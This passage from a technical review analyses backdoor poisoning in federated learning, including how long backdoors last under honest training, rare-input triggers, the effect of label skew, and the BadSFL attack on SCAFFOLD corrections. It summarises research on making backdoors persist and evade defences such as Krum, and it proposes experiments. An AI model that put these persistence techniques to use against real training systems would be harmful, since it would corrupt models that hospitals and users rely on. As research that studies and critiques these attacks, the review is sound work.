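| 30% | 40 | 169 |
| 25% | 250 | 382 |
| 20% | not within 919 rounds | not reported |

The same backdoor is gone almost at once by the usual 50% standard but still active after 900 rounds by a 20% standard. The shortest time the middle column can show is 20 rounds. In the 25% row, the success rate settles below 25% after 250 rounds but spends 382 rounds above it, so it must have risen again after "settling". Even an unpoisoned model would miss some crimes in dim footage, so part of the lingering 20–25% success rate may be ordinary error.

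### How honest training overwrites a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues explain why a backdoor fades with a model in which it depends on a single parameter. Suppose the clean value is 0.50 and the attacker has moved it to 0.70. The honest participants train only to reduce the error on their own data. If 0.50 gives them a lower error than 0.70, their updates push the parameter back. If the parameter hardly affects their error, it stays near 0.70 and the backdoor survives. A real backdoor is spread over many parameters, so honest training usually wears it down gradually.

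An attacker who controls the training software can exploit this. Zhang and colleagues had the attacker find the small percentage of the shared model's parameters that had changed most in the previous round and leave them alone. In their main example, a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 honest rounds and to zero after 24. The modified one stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. Only one attacking device took part in each poisoned round, but the attacker had at least 40 such rounds in every experiment.

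Dao and colleagues later found that the method's benefit depends on whether the attackers share a dataset. Attackers with different data send updates that point in different directions and together change more of the parameters that honest training uses. A lone attacker has only one dataset, so it should avoid this problem. Dao and colleagues also point out that Zhang and colleagues used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which tends to make an attack look more effective than it is.

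Dai and Li tested which honest examples overwrite a backdoor. Their attacker had seven photographs of cars in front of a striped wall, labelled "bird", and replaced the whole shared model with a backdoored one in round 3,000. They repeated the honest training after that round, each time removing a different class of image from the honest participants' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

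Ordinary photographs of cars weaken the backdoor because they resemble the poisoned images but are labelled "car", so training on them also pulls the poisoned images back towards "car". Dai and Li think that photographs of birds help the backdoor because they keep reinforcing the features that the model now associates with both birds and the poisoned images. Building on this, their attack trains the local model to represent poisoned images more like birds and less like cars, which extended backdoor lifespans by a factor of 1.2 to 4.

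Earlier observations fit the same explanation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and suspected that green cars were closer to the honest participants' data. In Zhang and colleagues' text experiments, an ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds with a three-word trigger, 54 with two words and 32 with one common word. People type a common word far more often than a particular phrase, so honest training corrects a one-word backdoor more often.

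Backdoors also fade in models trained without federated learning. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) studied models that their owners keep updating as the data change, and found that training on fresh data gradually erases backdoors.

### A toy model of poisoning and forgetting

While an attacker is active, its updates strengthen the backdoor and honest training weakens it. A toy model can illustrate the outcome, though its numbers are not estimates for any real system. Let s be the strength of the backdoor, from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the attacker's own model.

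- In every round, honest training removes a fraction λ of the strength, so s becomes (1 − λ)s.
- In every tenth round the attacker takes part, and s then moves a tenth of the way to 1.

This is the average schedule of one attacker among 100 participants when the server draws ten per round. If S is the strength just after one poisoned update, the strength just after the next is

S′ = 0.9 · (1 − λ)¹⁰ · S + 0.1

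The peaks stop rising when S′ = S, which gives

S = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 · (1 − λ)¹⁰)

For λ = 0.02, ten rounds of forgetting leave 82% of the strength, and the peak settles at 0.1 / 0.265 ≈ 0.38. For λ = 0.1, they leave 35%, and the peak settles at 0.1 / 0.686 ≈ 0.15, not far above the 0.10 that one poisoned update produces by itself. Without forgetting, the strength would approach 1 in both cases.

The same calculation works for other settings. In the table, the five hospitals join every round, and the ten attackers among 100 participants supply a tenth of every average.

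| Forgetting per round | Peak, one attacker among 100 | Peak, ten attackers among 100 | Peak, one of five hospitals | Honest rounds until the strength has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 35 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 7 |

Faster forgetting most weakens the backdoor of the lone attacker in the large pool, because the backdoor fades for ten rounds between the attacker's turns. The hospital's backdoor weakens much less because the hospital renews it every round.

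A backdoor's strength differs from its attack success rate. In the earlier example of a green car, the label flipped only after the model had moved 44% of the way to the attacker's model. A lone attacker among 100 participants would never reach that point at a forgetting rate of λ = 0.02, but would at any rate below about 0.015, so a small difference in forgetting can decide whether the attack works. This threshold also helps explain why measured success can drop to zero. If the Reddit backdoor had lost a constant fraction of its strength per round and halved in 11 rounds, 22% would have remained after 24. Measured accuracy was 0% by then, perhaps because the remaining backdoor was too weak to change the model's answer.

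Differences between participants' data can change λ. Suppose each honest participant with pictures of cars undoes a fifth of the green-car backdoor during local training, and the others undo none of it. If half of the participants have car pictures, the average update undoes a tenth, so λ = 0.1. If label skew concentrates the same pictures at one participant in ten, λ falls to 0.02 and the lone attacker's peak rises from 0.15 to 0.38. This probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that a participant with five times as many car pictures corrects the backdoor no more thoroughly. Dai and Li's result for birds suggests that skew can also have the opposite effect, because a backdoor fades sooner when honest participants have few examples with the attacker's chosen label. Label skew can therefore prolong or shorten a backdoor's life, depending on which classes become scarce.

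In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) analyse a related contest between poisoned and honest updates, using a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. Trainers update the model one at a time, without averaging, so a poisoned step has its full effect. The backdoor becomes active after τ poisoned steps and inactive again after π + 1 honest steps in a row. They measured τ = 2 and π = 27 for an image classifier.

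If a tenth of the trainers are malicious, their formulas with these values give a backdoor that is active 64% to 95% of the time in the long run. The lower figure assumes that one honest step wipes out a half-finished attack, and the higher one that honest steps leave it intact. With τ = 5 and π = 10, the range in their table is 0.02% to 69%. Persistence alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a backdoor is active, which also depends on how quickly honest training erases an incomplete attack.

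### The argument about rare inputs

If honest examples near the trigger erase a backdoor, an attacker should choose inputs that honest participants hardly ever have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) made this case in *Attack of the Tails* and called a backdoor that uses such inputs an edge-case backdoor. Their examples include photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and sentences about Athens that end in an insult. They define a rare set as one where every input x has probability P(x) ≤ p, for some small p above zero.

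1. Honest training erases a backdoor mainly when honest participants hold similar inputs with their correct labels.
2. Few honest participants hold inputs from the rare set.
3. Test data contain few such inputs as well, so main-task accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor.
4. The further the backdoor inputs are from ordinary ones, the less the attacker may have to change the model to relabel them.

It follows that a backdoor on rare inputs should be easier to plant, harder to notice and slower to fade.

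Wang and colleagues tested the first premise on five image and text tasks by giving some honest participants correctly labelled examples from the rare set. On every task, the attack became less effective as honest participants held a larger share of those examples. It remained fairly strong when the attacker held half of them and about 2% of the honest participants held the rest. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2020, had expected a much weaker attack at that point. The attack may have stayed strong partly because the attacker took part more often than any given honest participant. In the CIFAR-10 task, the attacker took part every ten rounds, while the server picked each honest participant about once every 20 rounds.

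On this schedule, the attacker kept returning until the end of the run, so the main experiments measured the backdoor under continuing attack and do not show how long it would have lasted once the attacks stopped. Wang and colleagues also tested other attack frequencies, down to once every 100 rounds, and report that data poisoning still planted the backdoor gradually if training ran long enough. In the toy model, when the attacker returns every 100 rounds, the backdoor's strength never exceeds 0.11 at λ = 0.02 but reaches 0.54 at λ = 0.001. Their result therefore suggests that honest training barely weakened these backdoors, which indirectly supports the argument.

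The second premise is more doubtful, because a rare input can resemble common ones. An airliner in unusual colours is still an aeroplane, and honest participants may hold many pictures of aeroplanes. One reviewer found that the paper only loosely defined how to construct rare sets, and noted that almost any image from outside a dataset of handwritten digits would count as rare by its method.

The paper also contains three mathematical results, two of them about detection. Theorem 1 states that if small changes to inputs can fool a network, and its internal activations meet a technical condition, then a small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. If so, guaranteeing that a model has no backdoors is at least as hard as guaranteeing that it has no adversarial examples. A reviewer doubted that real networks meet the condition, because their activations tend to be strongly correlated.

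Under Proposition 1, even if a defender has the finished network and a function that gives the correct label for every input, deciding whether the two always agree is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Under Proposition 2, if inputs are uniformly distributed, someone can construct a network whose backdoors occupy such a small region that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss them. A reviewer asked how strong the assumption of uniform data was. Both propositions are about worst cases, so they do not rule out finding the backdoors that actual attackers plant. They also do not cover a server that compares the participants' updates before averaging them.

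### The argument under common test conditions

Dao and colleagues compared fixed, rare-input and optimised triggers under the same conditions in BackFed. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 participants with label skew (α = 0.5), and the server drew ten per round. They first trained a clean model for 2,000 rounds. Over the next 300 rounds, ten malicious participants poisoned their data whenever the server drew them. Training then continued for 300 rounds without poisoning. For FEMNIST, the server drew 30 of the 3,550 writers per round, and 10% of the writers were malicious.

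The results for plain averaging are below. "Success at the end" is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the lifespan uses a threshold of 50%. A3FL optimises a small patch against the current shared model, and IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | Success at the end | Highest success | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed patch | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
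| CIFAR-10, rare inputs | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised (A3FL) | 96.9% | 98.2% | 299 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 299 |
| FEMNIST, fixed patch | 65.2% | 67.9% | 48 |
| FEMNIST, rare inputs | 91.6% | 94.0% | 198 |
| FEMNIST, optimised (A3FL) | 60.1% | 61.6% | 40 |
| FEMNIST, optimised (IBA) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 299 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that rare-input backdoors generally last longer than fixed patches, although this depends on the dataset. Only the FEMNIST rows support this. On CIFAR-10, the rare-input attack has a lifespan of 0 and the fixed patch 263, but the rare-input backdoor averaged 46.6% at the end of the attack, already below the threshold. Its lifespan would have been 0 even if it had never faded, so this result doesn't refute the argument about rare inputs. It shows that rare inputs were no easier to backdoor on CIFAR-10, but not how fast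 the backdoor faded.

The starting level distorts the FEMNIST comparison as well. The fixed patch had to lose only 15 percentage points to cross the threshold, while the rare-input backdoor had to lose 42. If each success rate had fallen by a constant fraction per round, the fixed patch would have lost about 0.55% of its success rate per round and the rare-input backdoor about 0.31%. By this rough measure, the rare-input backdoor still faded more slowly, but the rates differ less than twofold, compared with the fourfold difference in lifespan.

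A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor's success rate was still above 50% when the experiment ended. The backdoor might have failed soon afterwards or lasted for thousands of rounds. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds and found that success stayed high with an optimised trigger but declined with a fixed one. *SPA* (2025) reports success above 90% for more than 900 honest rounds, after three attackers had been active for 100 rounds. Its attack moves the poisoned images towards the model's existing features for the chosen label, so honest training is less likely to undo the backdoor.

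However, an optimised trigger can have a long lifespan even if the model retains no effects of the poisoning. In the tests mentioned earlier, such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so they could stay above a 50% threshold even after honest training had erased the poisoning's effects. Dao and colleagues also report, in the abstract of a later version of *BackFed*, that errors in the published code of several attacks had inflated the original results.

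All these figures come from experiments in which attackers made up ten of 100 participants, or 10% of the writers. On CIFAR-10, the server received about 300 poisoned updates during the attack, but a lone attacker would have sent only about 30. In the toy model, that difference raises the peak from 0.38 to 0.85 at λ = 0.02. The lifespans in the table are therefore a poor guide to what one phone could achieve, though they may be closer to what a hospital that joins every round could achieve.

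In Dao and colleagues' tests, higher server learning rates helped the fixed patch during the attack but also made the backdoor fade quickly once the poisoning stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor grew slowly and lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

The toy model behaves the same way, because the server's learning rate scales poisoned and honest updates alike. At a rate of 0.1, the lone attacker moves the model a hundredth of the way instead of a tenth, and forgetting drops from 2% per round to 0.2%. After 300 rounds of attack, the peak strength is 0.20 instead of 0.38, but it then takes nearly 350 honest rounds, instead of 35, to halve. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. If they did the same for plain averaging, that low rate probably explains much of the fixed patch's 263-round lifespan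 on CIFAR-10, and the same patch would fade sooner in a system that adopts the full average every round.

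## Whether greater differences between data sources help or hinder the attack

Label skew affects how long a backdoor lasts, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the attack more or less likely to succeed in the first place. When participants' data differed more, some researchers measured lower attack success rates, some higher, and others almost no change. In the few direct comparisons that used a lone attacker and plain or nearly plain averaging, the success rate fell or barely changed. The clearest increases occurred with groups of attackers.

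### The argument that differences hinder

One line of reasoning starts from the attacker's own data and training.

1. Under label skew, a participant has many examples of a few classes and hardly any of the others, so local training fits the features of the common classes very closely.
2. Those features compete with the trigger, and the local model learns the backdoor less well.
3. The attacker's data lack many of the classes that the trigger should convert, so the backdoor may fail on them.
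4. Honest updates vary more, so a backdoor that suits the current shared model may not suit the next one.

Zawad and colleagues use the first two premises to explain their results, and suggest that in the extreme case the trigger becomes noise compared with the local features. They did not test this separately, and there is some reason to doubt it, since a patch looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. That should make it one of the easier things to learn.

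To illustrate the third premise, suppose the chosen label is "bird" and the attacker has only pictures of birds. Patching them teaches the model nothing, because they are already labelled "bird". If the attacker has only pictures of cats, the model learns to label patched cats "bird" but may still label patched trucks "truck".

The attacker may also have few images of its chosen class. At α = 0.1, a participant with 500 images has only about three from each of its seven rarest classes. An attacker that picks the label without looking at its data has a 70% chance of picking one of those seven. *SPA* names this shortage as the main difficulty that skew creates for an attacker. It matters most for attacks that rely on genuine images of the chosen class, as the one in *SPA* does. An attacker using a fixed patch can relabel whatever images it has, or choose a label that is common in its data.

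The fourth premise is the starting point of *DOPA*, and it applies mainly to triggers that the attacker optimises against the shared model.

### The argument that differences help

The opposing argument is about the honest participants.

1. Under label skew, fewer honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of any given class.
2. Fewer honest updates therefore counteract the backdoor.
3. Honest updates also point in more varied directions and partly cancel out, while the attacker keeps pulling the same way.
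4. The shared model is less accurate and less stable, which makes it easier to change.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) uses the first two premises to explain why enlarged malicious updates overpower honest ones at α = 0.1. To see how much the first premise can matter, suppose the server draws nine honest participants alongside the attacker. If half of all honest participants have pictures of cars, the chance that none of the nine has any is 0.2%. If only one in ten has them, the chance is 39%, so the green-car backdoor often gets through a round without correction.

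However, those few participants may correct the backdoor more thoroughly because each has more car pictures. The premise is also weaker for an artificial patch, because honest participants' ordinary images can counteract it only indirectly.

The third premise also needs qualification. Nine updates of equal length add up to about three times the length of one if their directions are unrelated, and nine times if they all point the same way. But skew tends to make each update longer, because each participant moves further towards its own data. If the unrelated updates became three times as long, their sum would be about as large as if the original updates had all pointed the same way. The sum would still point in a different direction each round, so a persistent attacker could gain over many rounds even if it gained nothing in one.

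Instability could help or hinder the attack, since a model that changes easily may pick up a backdoor easily but also lose it easily. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) reports that both main-task accuracy and backdoor success were lower at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5. It attributes this to unequal amounts of data as well as unequal classes.

Greater skew gives the attacker a further advantage only when the server uses a defence. *MARS* (2025) found that existing defences generally become less effective as skew increases, a problem covered in the section on detection.

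### The first systematic test

In 2021, Zawad and colleagues used three datasets to measure the effect of data skew itself, which earlier attack papers had treated as a side issue.

| Data | Participants | Drawn per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST characters | 179 | 17 | 2,000 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 20 | 500 |

In the main experiment by Zawad and colleagues, half of the participants in each round were malicious and poisoned half of the examples in every batch. These participants used the divided trigger of Xie and colleagues and did not enlarge their updates. Zawad and colleagues raised the Heterogeneity Index from 0 towards 1 and ran the attack ten times at each level, giving the malicious participants a different mixture of classes each time.

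The median success rate fell as the index rose, and results varied more from run to run. The pattern was similar when Gaussian or Dirichlet sampling created the differences instead. The evidence from tweets is more limited than that from images because the tweets have only two classes, so the index can only be 0 or 1.

Part of the growing variation comes from the experiment's design. Across the ten runs, the attackers' mixtures of classes can be similar when every participant may hold all the classes, but entirely different when each may hold only one or two. The main experiment therefore changed the attackers' data along with everyone else's, so its results don't show which change lowered the success rate.

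In a second experiment, Zawad and colleagues left the honest participants' data unchanged and tried 25 class mixtures for the malicious participants. The attack's success still varied considerably, so the attackers' own data matter.

Zawad and colleagues then varied the number of attackers and the number of poisoned examples, and found no clear pattern. Two other attacks on images gave the same result. Lian and colleagues found that four attackers had an advantage over one, but in their experiment the additional attackers sent additional poisoned updates. Zawad and colleagues divided a fixed number of poisoned examples among the attackers, and also changed the class mixtures.

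These results are hard to apply to a lone attacker, mainly because such a large share of the participants were malicious. If half of every average pulls towards the same backdoored model, the shared model covers 94% of the distance to it in four rounds. A lone attacker among the 200 CIFAR-10 participants would take part in about one round out of ten and supply 5% of the average in that round. Dilution would be the lone attacker's greatest difficulty, but there is hardly any in the 2021 experiments. Zawad and colleagues found that multiplying the malicious updates by five or ten improved success only slightly, as one would expect if there was little dilution to overcome.

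Having so many attackers also reduces the effect of differences among honest participants. The design can show how skew harms the attackers' own training more clearly than it can show any benefit they get from weaker opposition by honest participants.

### Timing and class mixture

Zawad and colleagues then argued that skew is "more of a curse than a redemption", because attackers can adapt to it, for example by changing when the poisoned examples appear during local training.

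An experiment on FEMNIST varied which of each malicious participant's ten batches contained poisoned examples. Some attackers poisoned 10% of every batch. Others put the same number of poisoned examples into the first five batches, the middle five or the last five, at 20% per batch. Poisoning the last five worked best, probably because little ordinary training followed to weaken the backdoor. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with 80% fewer poisoned examples. The advantage of poisoning only the final batch over poisoning every batch equally grew as the index of differences between data sources rose.

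This option requires control over the order of the examples. Someone who tampers with a hospital's records but not its software cannot normally choose which batch the altered records end up in.

The other adaptation is to make the attacker's class mixture resemble the overall one. Zawad and colleagues measured the difference with the chi-squared distance:

χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Eᵢ is the share of class i in the whole training set, and Oᵢ is its share in the malicious data. With ten equally common classes, every Eᵢ is 0.1. If the attacker's data is split equally among five classes, Oᵢ is 0.2 for those five and 0 for the rest. Each of the ten classes then contributes 0.1² / 0.1 = 0.1, so the distance is 1. If the data is split equally between two classes, each of the two contributes 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and each of the eight missing classes contributes 0.1, so the distance is 4. If the data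 contains only one class, the distance is 9.

Unlike the Heterogeneity Index, this distance takes proportions into account, so the participant with 991 cat images in the earlier example scores 8.8.

Attacks with a smaller distance generally succeeded more often and more consistently. They could outperform attacks that used more poisoned examples but a less representative mixture. When Zawad and colleagues misled the attackers about the overall mixture, a countermeasure discussed later, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% at a distance of 0 to 18% at 0.9.

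Neither adaptation shows that skew itself raises the success rate. Poisoning the last batch made success less sensitive to skew, and using a representative mixture removed a disadvantage caused by skew. The second adaptation may be difficult on a single phone. If the phone has 500 images at α = 0.1, discarding surplus images to balance the classes would leave about 30 at most. The attacker could add images from elsewhere, unless they are an outsider who can alter only existing records.

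### Later results in both directions

Later studies make the disagreement easier to see. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) gave an attacker control of one participant in each of 100 randomly chosen rounds, and the server capped the size of updates. *DOPA* used one attacker among 100 participants, whom the server would select five times on average over 50 rounds of attack. *SPA* also used one attacker among 100, who took part about ten times.

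Two other studies used groups of attackers. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers control of 30% of the participants. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) introduced CollaPois, an attack in which all the attackers steer the shared model towards the same backdoored model. The table shows the second study's results for CollaPois when 1% of participants are malicious.

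| Attack | Attackers | Compared data | Success with less skew | Success with more skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, Wen and colleagues | One per attacked round | Even split, α = 1 | 57.1% | 47.4% |
| A3FL, tested in *DOPA* | One | α = 0.9, α = 0.1 | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| *DOPA* | One | α = 0.9, α = 0.1 | 100% | 99.99% |
| *SPA* on CIFAR-10 | One | α = 1,000, α = 0.5 | 100% | 99.65% |
| Hao and colleagues | 30% | Even split, α = 0.5 | 88.8% | 93.7% |
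| CollaPois | 1% | α = 100, α = 0.01 | 79.9% | 83.3% |

Wen and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for a simple attack by one participant. They tested two attacks, each with poisoning in random rounds and in consecutive rounds. They averaged success over five runs, measuring it both from the first poisoned update onwards and from the last poisoned update onwards. In all eight comparisons, success was 5 to 12 percentage points lower on skewed data. However, the attacker took part about twice as often as the server would select one participant among 100, and it enlarged its updates as far as the cap allowed. The result therefore does not directly apply to a hospital with tampered records.

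*DOPA* shows a much larger drop for A3FL, which fits its patch to the current shared model. DOPA's own attack avoids the drop by simulating several participants' training on the attacker's data and searching for a trigger that works on all the resulting models. This supports the premise that a trigger fitted to a single model transfers poorly when participants' data differ.

The size of the drop is uncertain because all the experiments in *DOPA* used a single random seed. At α = 0.1, one draw of the attacker's data may contain plenty of images with the chosen label and another almost none. The number of turns also varies randomly, and an attacker has an 11% chance of getting no more than two in 50 rounds. The attack of Zhang and colleagues, which avoids parameters that honest training often changes, had too few turns to succeed at either level of skew. Its success rate stayed near 1%, so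 greater skew could hardly lower it.

The near-perfect results for *DOPA* and *SPA* have the opposite problem. If an attack succeeds almost every time on evenly distributed data, an experiment cannot detect an improvement under skew and may miss a moderate loss of strength. *DOPA* reports that one of its optimised triggers worked 50% of the time on an unpoisoned model. Poisoning seems to account for much of the remaining success, but testing with a fixed patch would show more clearly how skew affects the poisoning.

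The increase that Hao and colleagues found is similarly hard to interpret. With skewed data, success rose for nine of their ten triggers, by an average of 4.86 points over all ten, while main-task accuracy fell from 89.9% to 86.7%. They suggest that less stable training made the model more vulnerable. Yet their triggers already succeeded 77.4% of the time on an unpoisoned model trained on evenly distributed data. Skewed training may have made the model easier for such patterns to fool without changing how well it learned the backdoor. Testing the triggers on an unpoisoned model trained with the same skew would help to show whether this was the case.

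CollaPois comes with the most detailed argument that skew helps. Lai and colleagues measured the angles between updates and found that honest ones spread out more as α fell. In ordinary data poisoning, the attackers' updates spread out as well, because each attacker trains on different data. CollaPois avoids this by giving all of them the same target. From the angles, Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share of attackers:

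|C| / |N| ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

|C| is the number of attackers and |N| the number of participants. In the worst case, honest updates push against the attackers, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angles by which they depart from direct opposition. Attackers multiply each update by a random factor between a and b to disguise it. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and no variation in the angles, the required share is 51% when opposition is direct, 32% at 60° and 2.6% at 80°.

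The formula reflects the attacker's advantage when other participants' updates point in different directions, but it counts any movement of the shared model towards the backdoored one as a successful round, whether or not the trigger works yet. The derivation also approximates the cosine of each angle. Beyond about 81° the required share becomes negative, so the formula is of little use for nearly unrelated updates.

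In the experiments, average success rose by only 3.4 points as α fell by a factor of 10,000. Lai and colleagues found modest changes over the same range for ordinary data poisoning and model replacement on tweets. Their success rate also counts test examples that already have the attacker's chosen label, so an accurate clean model would score about 50% on two equally common classes of tweets.

A lone attacker can use the same idea by aiming at one backdoored model each time the server draws the attacker. The earlier calculation of 69 draws for a phone was already based on this assumption, so the attacker's small share of the average remains a problem even with a consistent target.

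Lai and colleagues also measured the attack's success rate separately for each participant. On FEMNIST, participants whose class mixtures resembled the attackers' were the most affected. The most affected 1% had a similarity score of 0.95 and an attack success rate of 98%, compared with 0.85 and 32% for the least affected half. Participants were ranked by a score that included the success rate, which explains part of the gap in success but not the difference in similarity. An average success rate over all participants can therefore hide a serious risk to those whose data resemble the attacker's.

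*FedGraph* (2026), which studied language-model training, also concludes that skew strengthens backdoors. It reports average attack success of 61.82% under plain averaging at α = 0.1. Success remained high when the data were evenly distributed, so the attack did not require skew.

### Why the results disagree

These studies use "heterogeneity" for several different changes. Zawad and colleagues varied the attackers' class mixtures along with those of honest participants, and their second experiment suggests that the attackers' mixtures account for much of the effect. CollaPois depends less on each attacker's data because the attackers pool their data to train one backdoored model. An attack that pools data is weakened less by skew and can still benefit from scattered honest updates, but a lone attacker has nobody to pool data with.

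In the green-car example, the honest data can help or hinder the attack at the same α, depending on whether cars or birds become scarce. An average over many choices of class could therefore show almost no effect even if skew matters a great deal for each one.

The effect also depends on the trigger's design. Attacks with fixed patches became less successful in experiments by Wen and colleagues, whereas the attacks in *DOPA* and *SPA*, which adapt their triggers to the shared model, kept success rates close to 100%.

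A defence can reverse the effect of skew on the attack. In *DOPA*, A3FL lost most of its success under plain averaging as skew increased, but its success rose from 11% to 71% under Krum, a defence that adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. Honest updates were more scattered, so the malicious one was harder to distinguish from them. Once Krum selects a malicious update, no averaging dilutes it, which may explain why the attack did better with the defence than without it. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from a single random seed. Still, if a study reports only defended systems, readers could easily conclude that skew helped the backdoor when it had weakened the defence.

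When the backdoor is measured can also change whether skew appears to help or hinder the attack. Suppose a backdoor reaches a strength of 0.60 on even data and then loses 5% per round, while on skewed data it reaches only 0.42 but loses 2% per round. After five honest rounds, the strengths are 0.46 and 0.38, so skew appears to hinder the attack. After 20 rounds, they are 0.22 and 0.28, so skew appears to help. *DOPA* measured success in the ten rounds after the attack ended, whereas Wen and colleagues averaged over the rest of training; both choices are valid, but they measure different things.

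### An experiment for one attacker

None of these studies varies a single attacker's data and the honest participants' data independently. Researchers could do this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, using a server that selects ten per round and gives all participants equal weight.

Researchers would first set aside 500 images of each class for the attacker. The other 45,000 would go to the 99 honest participants in nearly equal amounts, so that label skew does not also create quantity skew. The honest data would have four levels of label skew: an even split, and α = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Independently of these, the attacker would always hold 500 images, drawn equally from ten, five, two or one classes. The chi-squared distance between the attacker's class distribution and an even split would then be 0, 1, 4 or 9, respectively.

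This gives 16 combinations. If the attack's success falls mainly as the attacker's distance rises, the attacker's unrepresentative data are the obstacle. If success rises as the honest participants' data become more skewed, while the attacker's data stay the same, either weaker opposition from those participants or a less stable model is helping the attack. Starting some runs from clean models with similar main-task accuracy would help separate those two explanations. The researchers should also vary whether the attacker has any images with its chosen label, since the chi-squared distance treats all missing classes alike.

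Each combination should be tested with both a fixed patch and a natural trigger, such as green cars. Repeating each test 20 times makes 640 runs, fewer than Lian and colleagues carried out. Runs being compared should draw participants in the same sequence, so that one attacker does not get more turns than another. Another 80 runs without an attacker, 20 for each level of honest skew, would show how often the triggers work on clean models.

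The experiment should measure the attack's success in every round of the attack and for several hundred honest rounds afterwards, first under plain averaging and only then with defences. A second version with five hospitals that all join every round would be worth the extra effort, because a single honest hospital may then be the only one with the examples that correct the backdoor.

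## How correction terms, personal models and peer networks change the spread

With plain averaging, every participant receives the same shared model, which carries the backdoor. Training systems for participants with very different data often add a correction to each local step, leave each participant with its own model, or have no server. In these systems, a backdoor can spread by other routes and reach some participants more than others.

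### A correction that honest participants apply

SCAFFOLD, a method from 2020, counters the drift of local training towards each participant's own data. It uses a record cₖ for each participant k, which holds the average direction in which that participant's data last pushed the parameters. The server keeps c, the average of these records over all N participants, and sends it out with the shared model. Each local step is then

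w ← w − η · (gₖ(w) − cₖ + c)

Here w is the local model, η is the local learning rate, and gₖ(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the current batch rises fastest. The participant subtracts its own usual gradient, cₖ, from gₖ(w) and adds the average one, c. After training, it replaces cₖ with the average gradient from its latest steps and returns the change in cₖ along with its update. The server adds 1/N of that change to c.

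Suppose two participants, A and B, start from a parameter value of 0.50, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Because their data differ, A's gradient is +0.4 and B's is −0.2. Without a correction, A steps down to 0.46 and B steps up to 0.52, and they move further apart with every local step. With cA = 0.4, cB = −0.2 and c = 0.1, both compute a corrected gradient of 0.1 and step to 0.49.

Now suppose B reports −0.8 instead of −0.2. The shared correction becomes (0.4 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.2, and A computes 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.2. A therefore raises the parameter to 0.52, although its own data favour a lower value. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents BadSFL, an attack that uses this weakness to make honest participants reinforce the backdoor through their own training.

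The BadSFL experiments had 20 participants, and the server drew half of them in each of 100 rounds. The images were sorted by label and divided into 200 blocks, and each participant received ten blocks at random. A participant would hold six or seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on average, so the label skew was moderate. The attacker took part from round 10 to round 40. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time within the first ten rounds of the attack, and it was still above 90% in round 100, 60 rounds after the attacker left. Earlier attacks fell below 50% after round 60, which is the basis for the claim that BadSFL lasts three times as long. Since its backdoor was still working when the experiment ended, the true ratio could be higher.

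It is unclear how much of this persistence comes from the false correction. The attacker also generated synthetic images of classes it lacked, optimised its model against a prediction of future rounds, and on CIFAR-10 trained at 50 times the honest participants' learning rate. The comparisons with other attacks change all of these at once. One of the three "backdoors" on CIFAR-10 relabelled every dog as a bird, without using a trigger. Running the same attack with an accurate correction, and again under plain averaging, would separate the causes.

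One reason to expect persistence is that the server only adds changes to c, so a participant's last report stays in the average after it leaves. If B drops out after reporting −0.8, A will keep raising the parameter until its own data produce an opposing gradient of 0.8. With 19 honest participants instead of one, an average gradient of 0.04 is enough to stop the movement, so the lasting effect is much weaker. A server could remove it by recomputing c whenever a participant leaves.

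A hospital with tampered records would follow the protocol and report its gradient accurately. Suppose the poisoned examples add e to that gradient. Under plain averaging, this adds e/N to the average update. Under SCAFFOLD, the hospital subtracts its usual gradient, including e, from its own steps, but all N participants add e/N through the shared correction c, so the average update again contains e/N. In this simplified arithmetic, the correction doesn't strengthen the attack, but honest participants' updates now carry nearly all of its effect. Discarding the hospital's update would hardly help unless the server also removed the hospital's contribution to c.

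### Models that stay partly local

Personalised federated learning gives each participant a model fitted to its own data. In one version, participants share only some of the layers. In an image classifier, for example, they can share the feature layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and keep private the final layer, which turns those features into a score for each class. In another version, participants share the whole model, and each then fine-tunes its copy by training it further on local data and keeps the result.

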